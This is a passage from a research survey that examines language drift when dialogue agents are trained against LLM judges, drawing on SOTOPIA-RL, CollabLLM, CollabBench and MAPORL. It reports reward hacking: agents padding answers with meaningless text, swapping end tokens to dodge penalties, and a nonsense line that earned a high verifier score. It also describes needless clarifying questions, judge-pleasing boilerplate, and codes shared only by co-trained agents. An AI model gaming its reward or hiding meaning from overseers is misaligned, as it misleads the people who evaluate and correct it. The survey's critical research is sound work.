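The human ratings are the most direct test. Four internal annotators rated goal completion in 28 conversations per method, without knowing which method had produced which agent. The first agent in the table uses the recipe from *SOTOPIA-π*, rebuilt on Qwen2.5-7B.

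| Agent | GPT-4o | People | Difference | Judge–human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal-only agent | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Full method | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

From the first agent to the last, human raters' scores rose by 0.48, about half as much as GPT-4o's. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gains extend to human evaluation, and this comparison supports them on the direction of the change. But from the goal-only agent to the full method, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.60 and the human scores by 0.09. Yet the correlation between the two sets of scores went up, which seems to show that GPT-4o agreed with people more.

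Both can be true because they measure different things. Write the judge's score for conversation i as

$$S_i = H_i + b + e_i$$

where H_i is people's score, b is the amount by which the judge overrates this agent on average, and e_i is whatever is left over, with an average of zero. The gap is b. The correlation depends on how e_i varies from one conversation to the next, and b has no effect on it at all. Here is a made-up case with four conversations per agent:

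| Agent | People's scores | Judge's scores | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5, 3, 9, 7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| After training | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 1.0 |

The judge ranks the second agent's conversations perfectly, but its scores show a one-point improvement that doesn't exist. In *SOTOPIA-π*, self-reinforcement of the untrained model similarly raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.86 while widening the gap from 0.36 to 0.64.

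Drift could even raise the correlation. While an agent uses a judge-pleasing style in only some conversations, the bonus for that style varies and disturbs the judge's ranking. Once the agent uses the style in every conversation, the bonus is the same everywhere and becomes part of b, so it no longer disturbs the ranking. The correlation could also rise without drift, because a better agent may produce clearer successes and failures, which are easier for anyone to rank.

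So the correlation of 0.866 is a good reason to use GPT-4o to pick out this agent's better conversations, but it doesn't justify trusting GPT-4o's comparison of two agents, because b may differ between them.

None of this establishes that the full method hacked its judge. GPT-4o's averages in the table match those for the full test set of 140 conversations, but people rated only 28, so the differences between GPT-4o's and people's averages may partly reflect the different samples. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4's average for one agent changed by 0.37 between samples of those two sizes, and the difference here grew by only 0.51. If people's ratings vary as much as they did in the earlier study, either a true improvement of 0.60 or a small decline could easily show up as an improvement of 0.09, so the ratings neither confirm nor refute the last 0.60 points. The rise in correlation from 0.754 to 0.866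 is also only about 1.2 standard errors.

### How much the agents talk

Length is the one feature of style that Yu and colleagues measured directly, and it changed a great deal.

| Agent | Words per utterance | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 37.2 | 14.4 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 35.5 | 10.8 |
| Goal-only agent | 51.8 | 19.4 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 19.6 |

The agent trained with the full method produced utterances twice as long as the clone's. Its conversations nearly always ran to SOTOPIA's limit of 20 turns, while the clone's usually ended sooner. The agent therefore produced about 2.8 times as many words per conversation as the clone.

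Yu and colleagues offer these figures as evidence of diversity. They worried that training might produce terse, templated replies that cut conversations short. The figures rule out terse replies but not templated ones, since a 76-word reply can follow a formula as easily as a 10-word one. Detecting templates would require counting repeated phrases or distinct wordings, and the diversity check does neither.

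In the original SOTOPIA study, Zhou and colleagues found that people averaged 16.8 words per turn in the hard scenarios, while GPT-4 averaged 45.5. GPT-4 always restated what the other side had said before answering, whereas people usually answered directly. Zhou and colleagues call this habit active listening and attribute it to training with human feedback, which they think made GPT-4 too helpful. The full SOTOPIA-RL agent uses about four and a half times as many words per turn as those people did, though the scenarios were not identical.

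People also did better than GPT-4 while using fewer words. With GPT-4 as the judge, people scored 6.15 on the goal when they talked to each other and 5.95 when they talked to GPT-4, while GPT-4 scored 4.85 against people. People opened with lower bids when haggling and held on to their goals longer, while GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise. Long turns therefore aren't necessary for success, and GPT-4 as a judge doesn't simply reward whoever talks most.

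Longer utterances may have raised SOTOPIA-RL's scores. The full method's utterances were 25 words longer than the goal-only agent's, and its scores were 0.60 higher from GPT-4o but only 0.09 higher from people. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4o overrated length. But the two agents were also trained with different rewards, and the knowledge reward may have encouraged longer turns that have more content. Length can't explain all of the overrating, because GPT-4o scored even the agent with the shortest utterances 1.43 points higher than people did.

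GPT-4o gave the clone and the full method the same believability score, 9.01, which includes how natural the agent sounds, even though the full method doubled the length of every utterance. By contrast, the guidelines for Yu and colleagues' human annotators include a sample rating with points deducted because a conversation kept seeming to wind down and then carried on.

### Later agents

Wang and colleagues used SOTOPIA-RL as a baseline for their own method, SocialRL, and got less favorable results than the original ones. On 259 new scenarios with four different partners, SOTOPIA-RL reached its goal 48.6% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the clone and 42.3% for the untrained model. It scored lower than both on improving the relationship. These results may understate what SOTOPIA-RL can do, because researchers don't always tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. Still, imitation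 alone produced most of the gain over the untrained model.

For their own agent, Wang and colleagues had people check the judges on 100 conversations. Human and judge scores correlated at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. But the paper doesn't report people's average scores alongside the judges', so the size of the gap between them is unknown.

One example from Wang and colleagues suggests that an agent can train against a judge without becoming gushing. Ethan wants to speed up his friend Benjamin's play in a board game without offending him. The untrained model politely agrees with everything and gets a goal score of 0. The trained one proposes a timer and settles the matter with "Deal. Ninety seconds, and no deep dives." This is only one selected conversation, and Wang and colleagues report that their agent still tends to compromise too much.

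Another option is to ask people which outcomes they prefer. For *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), three linguistics graduate students jointly picked the best outcomes. Such choices can show that people prefer one agent, but they aren't on the judge's scale, so they can't be used to measure how much the judge overrates the winner.

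Jiang and colleagues came closer to measuring tone. After self-play training, they had GPT-5 rate the agent on five other qualities, including how well it expresses empathy and seeks compromise. The agent improved more on these than on the dimensions it was trained on, which they interpret as emergent social skill. But GPT-5 had also supplied the training reward, and a human rater might have scored the agent differently. In their example of good empathy, the agent thanks its partner for an "important reminder" to be "more mindful about my emotional undercurrents", which might have impressed a human less.

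A judge's preferences can shape how agents talk even when the language model never changes. In *ALSO*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) kept the model frozen and gave both agents a small trained selector that chose among 12 written strategies on each turn. One evaluator supplied the reward, and GPT-4o, a held-out judge, scored the finished conversations. On the hard scenarios, the goal score rose from 6.52 to 7.11, while the relationship score nearly doubled, from 1.32 to 2.43.

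In Li and colleagues' main example, Sophia's goal is to tell her cousin's partner, Jasmine, that she is no longer welcome in Sophia's home. Without strategies, Sophia politely holds firm until the turns run out, and the reward is 0. With strategies, the selector picks an instruction to acknowledge the other side's position first and then continue with "At the same time". Sophia expresses her appreciation, offers a compromise and agrees to a couple more weeks, and the reward is about 0.89. Li and colleagues count this as resolving a deadlock, but someone who scored Sophia strictly on her stated goal might have preferred the first conversation.

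## What happens when agents are trained to collaborate?

Nobody can look up whether Sophia should have let Jasmine stay, so her agent's reward had to rest on an opinion. Collaborative work is easier to score because it produces something that can be tested, such as a document, a program or a laid table. Researchers who train agents for such work often add two rewards together, one for the result and one for a language model's opinion of the conversation. Some also charge for every token:

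$$R = T + J - \lambda N$$

T is the task result, J the judge's score for the conversation, N the number of tokens and λ the price of each. Suppose the agent picks up a new habit, such as ending every reply with a question. The habit raises the reward if

$$\Delta J > \lambda\,\Delta N - \Delta T$$

where Δ marks the change that the habit causes. A habit that spoils the work lowers T, so it has to earn that much more from the judge. If the habit does no harm to the work, only the token price discourages it. That price makes padding expensive, but a short phrase that pleases the judge costs almost nothing. The mixed reward can therefore restrain some drift and merely move the rest from long forms to short ones.

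### Looking two turns ahead

*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes training an assistant to ask before it acts. In one example, a user requests a Python function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes the function at once and, without asking, also converts the text to lower case and removes common words. The trained model first asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors.

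Scoring these two replies on their own gives the wrong answer. A judge scoring helpfulness rates the first higher because it looks more complete. Testing the code gives both replies zero, because the first reply's function is wrong and the second reply has no function yet.

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating what happens next. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, whose goal the assistant can't see. It continues the conversation from each candidate reply for up to two more turns, and does so three times. The average score of the resulting conversations is the reply's *multiturn-aware reward*:

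$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^{*}(t_{1:j},f)\right],\qquad R^{*}\approx T+J-\min(\lambda N,\,1)$$

Here m_j is the assistant's reply at turn j, t_{1:j} is the conversation up to and including that reply, and f is a simulated continuation. T compares the final document or answer with a reference, J is a language model's rating of interactivity from 0 to 1, and N counts the tokens the user has to read and write. In the Python example, the simulated user answers the questions and the assistant writes the right function, so the reply containing the questions gets the higher reward.

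Only the assistant, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, learns. It first learns from simulated conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant. In the version with the highest interactivity scores, it then trains in conversation with the simulated user, and each update makes high-reward replies more likely relative to low-reward ones.

The interactivity judge reads the conversation and the correct answer, then gives a score from 1 to 3. The assistant scores 3 if it is very engaging and asks "all relevant questions", 2 if it asks some, and 1 if it asks few. A judge that rewards questions is therefore following its rubric.

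### What the token price implies

Wu and colleagues set λ, the penalty per token, at 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.1 or 0.5. The penalty is capped at 1. They explain it as a way to encourage efficiency, which suggests they didn't expect the other two reward terms to keep conversations short. No run removes only the penalty, so the experiments don't show whether the assistant would have become wordy without it. They did train one version only on a judge's helpfulness rating and another only on the task result, but those versions also left out simulated future turns.

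A follow-up question takes perhaps 15 tokens, so its token penalty is small compared with the reward for a higher score from the judge. If the scores from 1 to 3 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one extra point adds 0.5, enough to offset the penalty for 5,000 tokens of document work or 1,000 tokens of code.

The table compares the untrained model with the trained one in simulated conversations.

| Task | Task score | Tokens per conversation | Judged interactivity |
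|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 → 36.8 | 2,490 → 2,000 | 0.46 → 0.92 |
| Code (pass rate) | 9.3% → 13.0% | 1,590 → 1,310 | 0.22 → 0.52 |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% → 16.5% | 3,400 → 2,370 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

Conversations got shorter on all three tasks, whereas in SOTOPIA-RL each utterance doubled in length. The work also improved, but most of the gain in reward came from the judge's interactivity score. For documents, with BLEU rescaled to run from 0 to 1, better text added about 0.05 to the reward, shorter conversations added another 0.05, and interactivity added 0.46. This breakdown is rough because it applies the training formula to test averages. A version trained with a different algorithm wrote better documents, with a BLEU score of 38.5, but scored only 0.78 for interactivity.

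In mathematics, the token penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens, so extra tokens beyond that add no further penalty. Even the trained model's conversations averaged more than 2,000 tokens, but length still fell by 30%. This may have happened because the penalty still applied in the early turns, or because an assistant that finds out what the user wants needs fewer long attempts.

### More questions, including needless ones

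The best way to measure a changed habit is to test whether the training carried over to new tasks. Wu and colleagues took an assistant trained on code and asked it questions, some ambiguous and some clear, about short passages. They recorded whether it answered or asked for clarification.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 16% | 10% |
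| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues count this as successful transfer, and average accuracy over the two kinds of question rose from 53% to 63%. But the assistant asked nearly three times as many needless questions as before.

The rubric's emphasis on questions might explain this. The simulated users might also explain it, because they are instructed to be vague early on, and an assistant that practises with vague users learns that asking questions usually helps. Training the assistant with the same simulated futures but without the judge's term would separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues compared several rewards but did not test this one.

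### What real users thought

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each person worked for at least eight turns with the untrained model, the same model prompted to be proactive, or CollabLLM, without knowing which.

CollabLLM's users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than the untrained model's users, and 64% found it highly engaging, compared with 43% for the untrained model. These results are good evidence that the training did more than raise a judge's scores. However, they can't be used to measure the gap between the judge's scores and people's ratings, because people rated the assistant from 1 to 10 on different qualities from the one the judge scored, and they rated documents they had just helped to write.

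One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another complained that CollabLLM had asked for information already given, which fits the results on needless questions. Wu and colleagues summarise such comments but don't count polite phrases or stock openings, so their study doesn't show whether the assistant's tone changed.

### Leaving out the judge's opinion of the conversation

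Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, trained assistants on similar tasks without rewarding interactivity. The reward was the task result minus a penalty per token, which they included "to discourage verbosity". They report the penalty as 0.005 per thousand tokens, but their published scores are consistent only with 0.05. They trained both the assistant and a model that divides the reward among the assistant's turns, and kept the simulated user fixed.

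Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in 16 ways. On document writing, the untrained model used 2,400 tokens per conversation, and 15 of the 16 trained versions used between 360 and 1,100. On medical consultations, where the assistant has to question a patient before diagnosing, the untrained model used 280 tokens, and all 16 trained versions used between 460 and 1,120. Their diagnosis scores at least doubled.

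Under the same penalty, conversations were shorter on one task and longer on the other. An increase in length is therefore weak evidence of drift toward a judge when the task calls for more talk. The medical result was still subject to a judge's influence, because a language model scored the diagnosis and advice. Wang, Chen and colleagues don't report the assistants' tone.

### Partners who need reassurance

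*CollabBench* (2026) trains a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to collaborate in two-player games. In one game the players search a house for objects and put them in the right place, and in the other they cook and serve onion soup. The model's partner is DeepSeek-V3.1, which doesn't learn and takes on a range of personalities, including an anxious player who keeps asking for confirmation.

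At every step, the agent writes its reasoning, a message and an action. The partner receives the message only if the action is to send it. The agent earns a reward for the whole game, based on speed or soups served. At each step, it also earns 0.01 for sending a message and up to 0.25 from a judge, and loses 0.1 for an invalid action.

The judge gives a single score from 0.1 to 1 for helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. It bases the score on the partner's personality profile, the recent history and everything the agent wrote, including private reasoning and messages the agent never sends. An agent could therefore earn reward for considerate thoughts that don't affect its partner.

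The researchers also trained a version on the game result alone. These are the results for the household game when the agent plays the first role:

| Training | Steps to finish | Tokens per step | Helpfulness (0 to 5) | Empathy (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 240 | 1.22 | 2.50 |
| Game result only | 58.4 | 160 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| Game result and judge | 71.6 | 230 | 1.43 | 3.33 |

The version trained on the result alone nearly stopped sending messages, because each message uses up a step. So a reward can change how an agent talks even without a judge. Adding the judge kept the agent talking but added 13 steps per game.

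Tokens per step did not rise above their starting level, but the count combines reasoning, message and action, so shorter reasoning could have hidden longer messages. The empathy scores come from DeepSeek-V3.1, and the scoring formula automatically deducts up to 2 points from an agent that sends messages in fewer than 15% of its steps, which may explain part of the silent agent's low score.

Fifteen people then played the household game with all three versions. They rated the fully trained agent highest on all three qualities and described the version trained without the judge as efficient but cold. People evidently valued some of what the judge rewarded, although the sample was small.

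Such a judge can be more reliable on some qualities than on others. When the researchers compared judges with human raters, a Qwen2.5 judge with 14 billion parameters had a rank correlation with people of 0.74 on empathy but only 0.28 on helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached about 0.75 on both. An agent trained with the smaller judge would get a fairly clear signal about empathy and a noisy one about helpfulness, so it could learn to favor empathy.

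The researchers foresaw that an agent might exploit the reward by sending many empty messages, so they combined the small reward for sending a message with the judge's assessment of quality. They also note that language models' messages can be "template-like" and carry little information. They don't report how often their agent reused a phrase, so the experiment doesn't measure formulaic style.

### When satisfaction is the whole reward

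*PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the task result. Its agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, talks for up to eight rounds with a simulated user who has a hidden preference. One such user is Yining, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen, and she withdraws if the assistant offers advice.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the personas, and it also plays the users and judges the conversations. Training updates only the agent. The judge reads the full dialogue, the persona, the hidden preference and a list of behaviours that should raise or lower satisfaction. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 that covers five qualities, including emotional appropriateness and consistency.

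The simulated user, Yining, acts on the same list as the judge. If the agent reflects her feelings back to her, the instructions tell her to open up and the judge to approve. Her reaction is therefore not independent evidence that the agent listened well.

The agent passed the judge's threshold of 0.70 in 64% of conversations, compared with 55% for ordinary GRPO. Wang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked these scores, and they report nothing on length, tone or exploitation of the judge, so it is unknown whether the agent's style drifted. One reason to expect less uniform language is that the training personas cover 32 hidden preferences. Some personas want sympathy and others want practical advice, so a single style can't suit them all.

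The training method also changes how much a small bonus counts. Where ordinary GRPO divides a reply's lead by its own group's standard deviation, PB-GRPO divides by one pooled over users with the same preference:

$$\hat{A}_{q,i}=\frac{r_{q,i}-\mu_q}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

Here r is the reward for reply i to prompt q, μ_q is the average for that prompt, σ_k is the pooled standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the earlier groups, with scores of 7, 7, 7, 8 and 7, 7, 7, 7.1, the top replies both had an advantage of 1.73. If the two groups share a preference, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.31, and the advantages become 2.4 and 0.24. A slight bonus for wording would then have less influence wherever other replies differ substantially. The researchers introduced the change to make training more stable and did not test its effect on style.

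### One message under two scorers

The judge's instructions in *CollabBench* include two sample messages about a missing apple. In the warm one, the agent begins, "Don't worry! The lost apple might be in the kitchen," then offers to go look, says that they are almost done, and ends with a cheer. The plain one is "I'm heading to the kitchen to check for the apple."

The instructions give the warm message as an example of high interactivity and the plain one as an example of moderate interactivity. The judge is supposed to assess the interaction, not whether the task succeeds. Scoring correctness would only require checking whether the kitchen was the right place.

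| Message | Rapport judge | Correctness scorer, apple in the kitchen | Correctness scorer, apple elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | High | Right | Wrong |
| Plain | Moderate | Right | Wrong |

The rapport judge gives the warm message an advantage even when that message sends both players to the wrong room. This may be reasonable, since the partner in the example is rushed and frustrated and might welcome encouragement. An ideal correctness scorer gives the agent no reason to prefer one tone over the other.

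In *MAPORL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a scorer of the second type. Several small language models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. A *verifier*, trained beforehand on solutions labelled right or wrong, reads the question and an agent's solution and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It correctly classified 91% of mathematics solutions and 92% of solutions to problems about whether one statement follows from another.

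All the agents learn, while the verifier stays fixed. In one version of the reward, an agent earns the average of its own current score and the group's average score in each later round. If an agent's first answer is wrong and scores 0.17, but the group then averages 0.84 in the final round, that first answer earns about 0.50. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a mistake that helps the group. Because the agents learn together, they could also develop private conventions, but Park and colleagues did not test the agents' messages on an outside reader.

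The discussions became more useful after training. On mathematics problems, untrained agents fell from 67.7% correct in the first round to 64.0% in the third, while agents trained on the other type of problem rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. These figures compare the agents' answers with the true answers, so they don't depend on the verifier.

Even so, the agents learned to exploit the verifier. Their answers first became too short, so Park and colleagues penalized anything under 50 tokens. Some agents avoided the penalty by ending their answers with a different token. On the problems about statements, agents met the minimum length with meaningless text until the researchers added a check for real reasoning. Agents also repeated tokens and added stray text after the final answer, so the researchers added two more penalties. Park and colleagues say the penalties greatly reduced these exploits, but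 they don't report how often the exploits occurred.

They didn't measure tone either, though none of the tricks they list involves courtesy. Wording can still affect a correctness verifier's scores because it estimates correctness from text. A program with an answer key would check only the answer. In one discussion, two trained agents correctly worked out that a flag had eight rows of five stars. The one that set out its steps clearly scored 0.224, while the other scored 0.903 with an answer that included the line "Reward reasoning validates as concise completion computation completion". The two scores may come from different verifiers, since Park and colleagues built more than one for different models, but the nonsense did not prevent a high score.

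## How does drift toward a judge differ from drift between agents?

Drift toward a judge differs from drift between agents in what training maximises, and the look of a text is a poor guide to which kind of drift produced it. The line "Reward reasoning validates as concise completion computation completion" looks like a private code, but its score came from a verifier that wasn't learning. Two agents had given *Mike has a hat*, which looks like ordinary English, a meaning that no outsider could guess.

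### Swapping two messages

When a speaker and a listener learn together, training maximises

$$J_{\text{pair}}(\pi_s,\pi_l)=\sum_{o,m,a}p(o)\,\pi_s(m\mid o)\,\pi_l(a\mid m)\,R(o,a)$$

This is the expected reward from the earlier toy game, with situation o, message m, action a and reward R. When a speaker learns from a fixed judge, training maximises

$$J_{\text{judge}}(\pi_s)=\sum_{o,m}p(o)\,\pi_s(m\mid o)\,S(o,m)$$

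where S is the judge's score. In the first formula, the message links two policies that can both change. In the second, every message has a score that training cannot alter.

Suppose only Donovan can see which film still has seats, the comedy or the thriller. He sends Noah one word, "comedy" or "thriller", and Noah buys the tickets. Both agents earn 1 if Noah buys tickets for the film with seats, and 0 otherwise.

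| | Noah buys the film named | Noah buys the other film |
|---|---|---|
| Donovan names the film with seats | 1 | 0 |
| Donovan names the full film | 0 | 1 |

Plain English earns the maximum reward, and so does English with the two messages swapped. In larger games too, swapping two messages in both the speaker's and the listener's policies relabels the terms of the sum without changing the total. With ten messages for ten meanings, 10! (about 3.6 million) codes earn the same reward, and English is one of them.

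This doesn't mean that a pair will leave English. Let d be the probability that Donovan's agent names the film with seats, and n the probability that Noah's agent buys the film named. Then

$$J=dn+(1-d)(1-n),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial d}=2n-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial n}=2d-1$$

If both agents start with good English, say d = n = 0.9, both slopes are positive and training strengthens the plain code. If both start at 0.4, the slopes are negative and the pair settles on its mirror image. The symmetry makes private codes possible, but training doesn't move a fluent pair toward them.

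However, real agents know some words much better than others. If Noah's agent misreads a rare word more than half the time, Donovan's agent gains by using it with its meaning reversed. A word that never affects Noah's choice has a slope of zero, so the reward does nothing to preserve it. That may be why the French-to-English translator lost so many of its grammatical words.

Suppose a fixed judge that knows which film has seats replaces the shared reward, giving 7 for the right name and 2 for the wrong one. If d is the probability of naming the right film, the expected score is 7d + 2(1 − d), which rises with a slope of 5 in d. Always naming the wrong film therefore scores five points lower per message than always naming the right one, however Noah, the listener, responds.

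A fixed listener also breaks the symmetry. With n fixed at 0.9, the slope for Donovan's agent is always 0.8. But a judge can also reward wording that carries no information about the film. If an opening "thank you" adds a point, the best message is a thank-you followed by the right film, which scores 8.

The symmetry remains wherever the judge gives equal scores. A judge without information about which film has seats can't score the mirror image lower. And if "thanks for being so open" and "I appreciate your honesty" score the same, two agents that learn together could use one to mean "I might give way" and the other to mean "I won't". The agents would reach better deals through this code, while the judge would score both phrases only as good manners. This prediction follows from the formulas, but none of the experiments on social agents described so far tested for it.

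### What the two objectives predict

The table sets out the main differences and whether each one rests on experiments or only on the argument above.

| | Speaker and listener learn together | Agent learns from a fixed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the wording serves | The training partner (shown) | The scorer, whether or not the partner benefits (shown) |
| What sets the direction | Chance and the starting language (predicted) | The judge's scores and the agent's starting habits (shown for mathematics answers) |
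| Can outsiders still read it? | Often not (shown in small models) | Usually, if the judge marks down nonsense (shown, with exceptions) |
| Do separate runs converge? | Not necessarily (predicted) | On similar habits, given the same start (predicted) |
| Effect of a change | A new partner misunderstands (shown) | A new judge withholds the bonus unless it has the same bias (shown) |

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which a judge set the direction of drift. An automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords from its own list of categories, and the new instructions made the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those keywords. The agent's parameters never changed, so the pull toward a judge's vocabulary doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

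Two runs with the same starting model, judge and KL penalty should move toward the same mix of replies. Their objective has exactly one best policy, because the average score is linear in the policy's probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex. The objective for two agents may have more than one best solution. A KL penalty on both agents would favour English over the other codes, which fits the picture game, where the loss with human listeners was smaller when the speaker had a KL penalty.

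Real runs may stop long before they reach the best policy, and their early course depends on what the agent produces. Lyu and colleagues took 14 kinds of worthless answer and multiplied how often the starting policy gave each one by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where a policy came to exploit its judge, the answer with the highest product was the first to spread. The answer with the highest acceptance rate was the first to spread in only 6 of those runs. In some runs, an answer with a higher acceptance rate took over later, provided the policy still produced it.

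Two agents trained against the same judge may pick up different habits at first and more similar ones later. The evidence for this comes from a small model's answers to mathematics problems, and the researchers had deliberately taught it the worthless answers beforehand. It is still only a prediction that the same will happen with polite phrases in dialogue.

One of those answers, a single opening bracket, also shows why the row on readability needs its condition. If a judge accepts a bracket, the policy has no reason to write English.

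Liu and colleagues found that policies trained against judges without reasoning lost their high scores when another model graded them, but some policies trained against reasoning judges kept theirs. In both cases, a person could still read what the policies wrote. This is the clearest practical difference from a private code between agents, which may be useless to anyone but the agents who share it.

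### When nobody scores the wording

Sullivan and Koller study training in which no listener or judge reads the model's reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and its reward depends only on the answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They prove three theorems about drift, which they measure as KL distance from human language.

The first theorem is that this reward permits unlimited drift. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller construct a series of policies that put more and more probability on the least human-like reasoning, always followed by the best answer. The expected reward never falls below its starting value, but the distance from human language grows without limit. The second theorem is that supervised training limits drift, because a model that fits a fixed set of examples at least as well as before can move only a limited distance from human language.

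The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable.

But this third result doesn't require any strange wording. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly and 40% give the same wrong answer, all in the same plain English. A model uses exactly those words but gets the answer right more often:

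| Chance of the right answer | Drift by the definition |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99.9% | 2.1 |
| 99.9999% | 4.9 |

The drift grows without limit because the model stops making a mistake that people make. Sullivan and Koller recognise that a change in the answers alone is enough for their proof, and they count it as language drift. They add that if a model still gives human-like reasoning that would lead people to the wrong answer, but answers correctly, its words must have changed meaning. This argument is persuasive for problems most people fail, but less so for problems some people already solve with sound reasoning, since the model can copy that reasoning.

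The theorems also don't establish how much drift ordinary training produces. Sullivan and Koller stress that a reward for correct answers permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it, and that a supervised model could in practice drift further than one trained with reinforcement learning. Similarly, Donovan and Noah's reward allowed the mirror image without favouring it.

A judge that scores every word removes most of this freedom in wording, but it doesn't limit drift. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the top-scoring reply every time. Its drift is infinite by the definition, because people sometimes give replies that this policy never gives. The judge's reward pulls the wording toward the top-scoring reply, whereas a reward for correct answers would not have affected the wording.

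Sullivan and Koller trained ten copies of each of three small base models on school mathematics, five with a reward for right answers and five with supervised training on worked solutions. They then cut each piece of reasoning short at ten points and asked other models, the readers, to guess the answer it would reach without seeing the question. In the first test, the readers were three small chat models, including one each from the Llama and Qwen families. In the second, they were sibling copies, trained the same way but with a different random seed.

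| Model | Accuracy, reward / worked solutions | Difference for chat models | Difference for siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% / 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% / 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% / 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The last two columns give the area between two legibility curves. A negative number means readers found the rewarded copies harder to follow than the supervised ones.

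The rewarded Llama and Gemma copies were harder for the chat models and for each other to follow. In one problem, a groomer charges 100 dollars, less a discount. A rewarded Llama copy wrote that the dog cost 100 dollars but still reached the right price for the grooming. In another problem, it wrote "2 fewer than 25" as 2 − 25 = 23.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. The difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result, which held for copies of similar accuracy (−0.15 for Llama and −0.14 for Gemma). But the supervised copies had all imitated the same worked solutions, so they already shared a style. The rewarded copies' legibility also fell less when siblings read them than when the chat models did, as might happen if the runs shared part of their drift. But the readers were different models, so the two columns are only loosely comparable.

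Qwen changed in the opposite direction. Before training, it often solved the problem and then kept inventing new questions, so about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, and that Qwen could mostly rely on what it already knew. This remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes from only three models and one set of problems.

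### Does polite padding count as language drift?

Sullivan and Koller leave reward hacking out of their study, but they accept that some of it is language drift "in the narrowest sense". Their example is a model that learned to repeat a single token because a sentiment classifier scored it highly.

Their own formula doesn't capture this distinction, because it measures distance from human language whatever the cause. In the film example, suppose that people thank Noah in 20% of replies and answer plainly in 80%, as the starting model does. Training against the judge raised the polite share to 93%. By the formula, drift rises from 0 to more than 1.6, even though a person might have given any of these replies. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* also defines drift by its result, as divergence from human language.

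There is a good case for the narrower use, because an invented code and stock phrases have different causes and probably need different remedies. A study that mixed them might reveal little about either. They may also arise under opposite conditions. Sullivan and Koller expect drift when a model can't earn the reward with behaviour it already has, but a model can already produce polite padding, so training only has to make it more frequent.

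If language drift is defined by its cause, researchers can't use the term until they know the cause. They usually notice strange or tiresome language before they look for the reason. It seems more useful to call all of it language drift and then add the cause, as in *judge-driven* or *co-adaptive* drift.

The division into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift doesn't fit padding well either. Padding is grammatical, so it isn't structural drift. But the usual measure, the log-probability of a message, could wrongly count padding as structural drift, because it adds up over words and so gives a long fluent reply a lower total than a short one. Dividing by length removes this effect.

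The term "semantic drift" applies only when the padding is untrue. If Donovan thanks Noah for being so open when Noah has said nothing, the sentence no longer matches the situation. But the thanks are accurate if Noah was open, however often Donovan repeats them.

Pragmatic drift comes closest to drift toward a judge, because it concerns the difference between what a speaker's words convey in training and what a person takes from them. Suppose half of Noah's remarks are good points. An agent that says "good point" after 60% of the good remarks and 10% of the others gives Noah useful feedback, since 86% of its praise follows a good remark. If training raises those rates to 98% and 94%, the figure falls to 51%, and Noah learns almost nothing from the praise. As in pragmatic drift, a person who took the phrase at face value would be misled, but here the phrase has lost most of its meaning and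 has no private one for a partner to recover.

All three categories were designed for individual messages. Padding is mainly a change in how often an agent says something, and it may not be noticeable in any single reply.

### Judges that change with the agent

We have assumed so far that the judge is fixed. Many recent methods use a copy of the agent as the judge, or train the judge during the same run, so we need to re-examine the symmetry argument for these methods.

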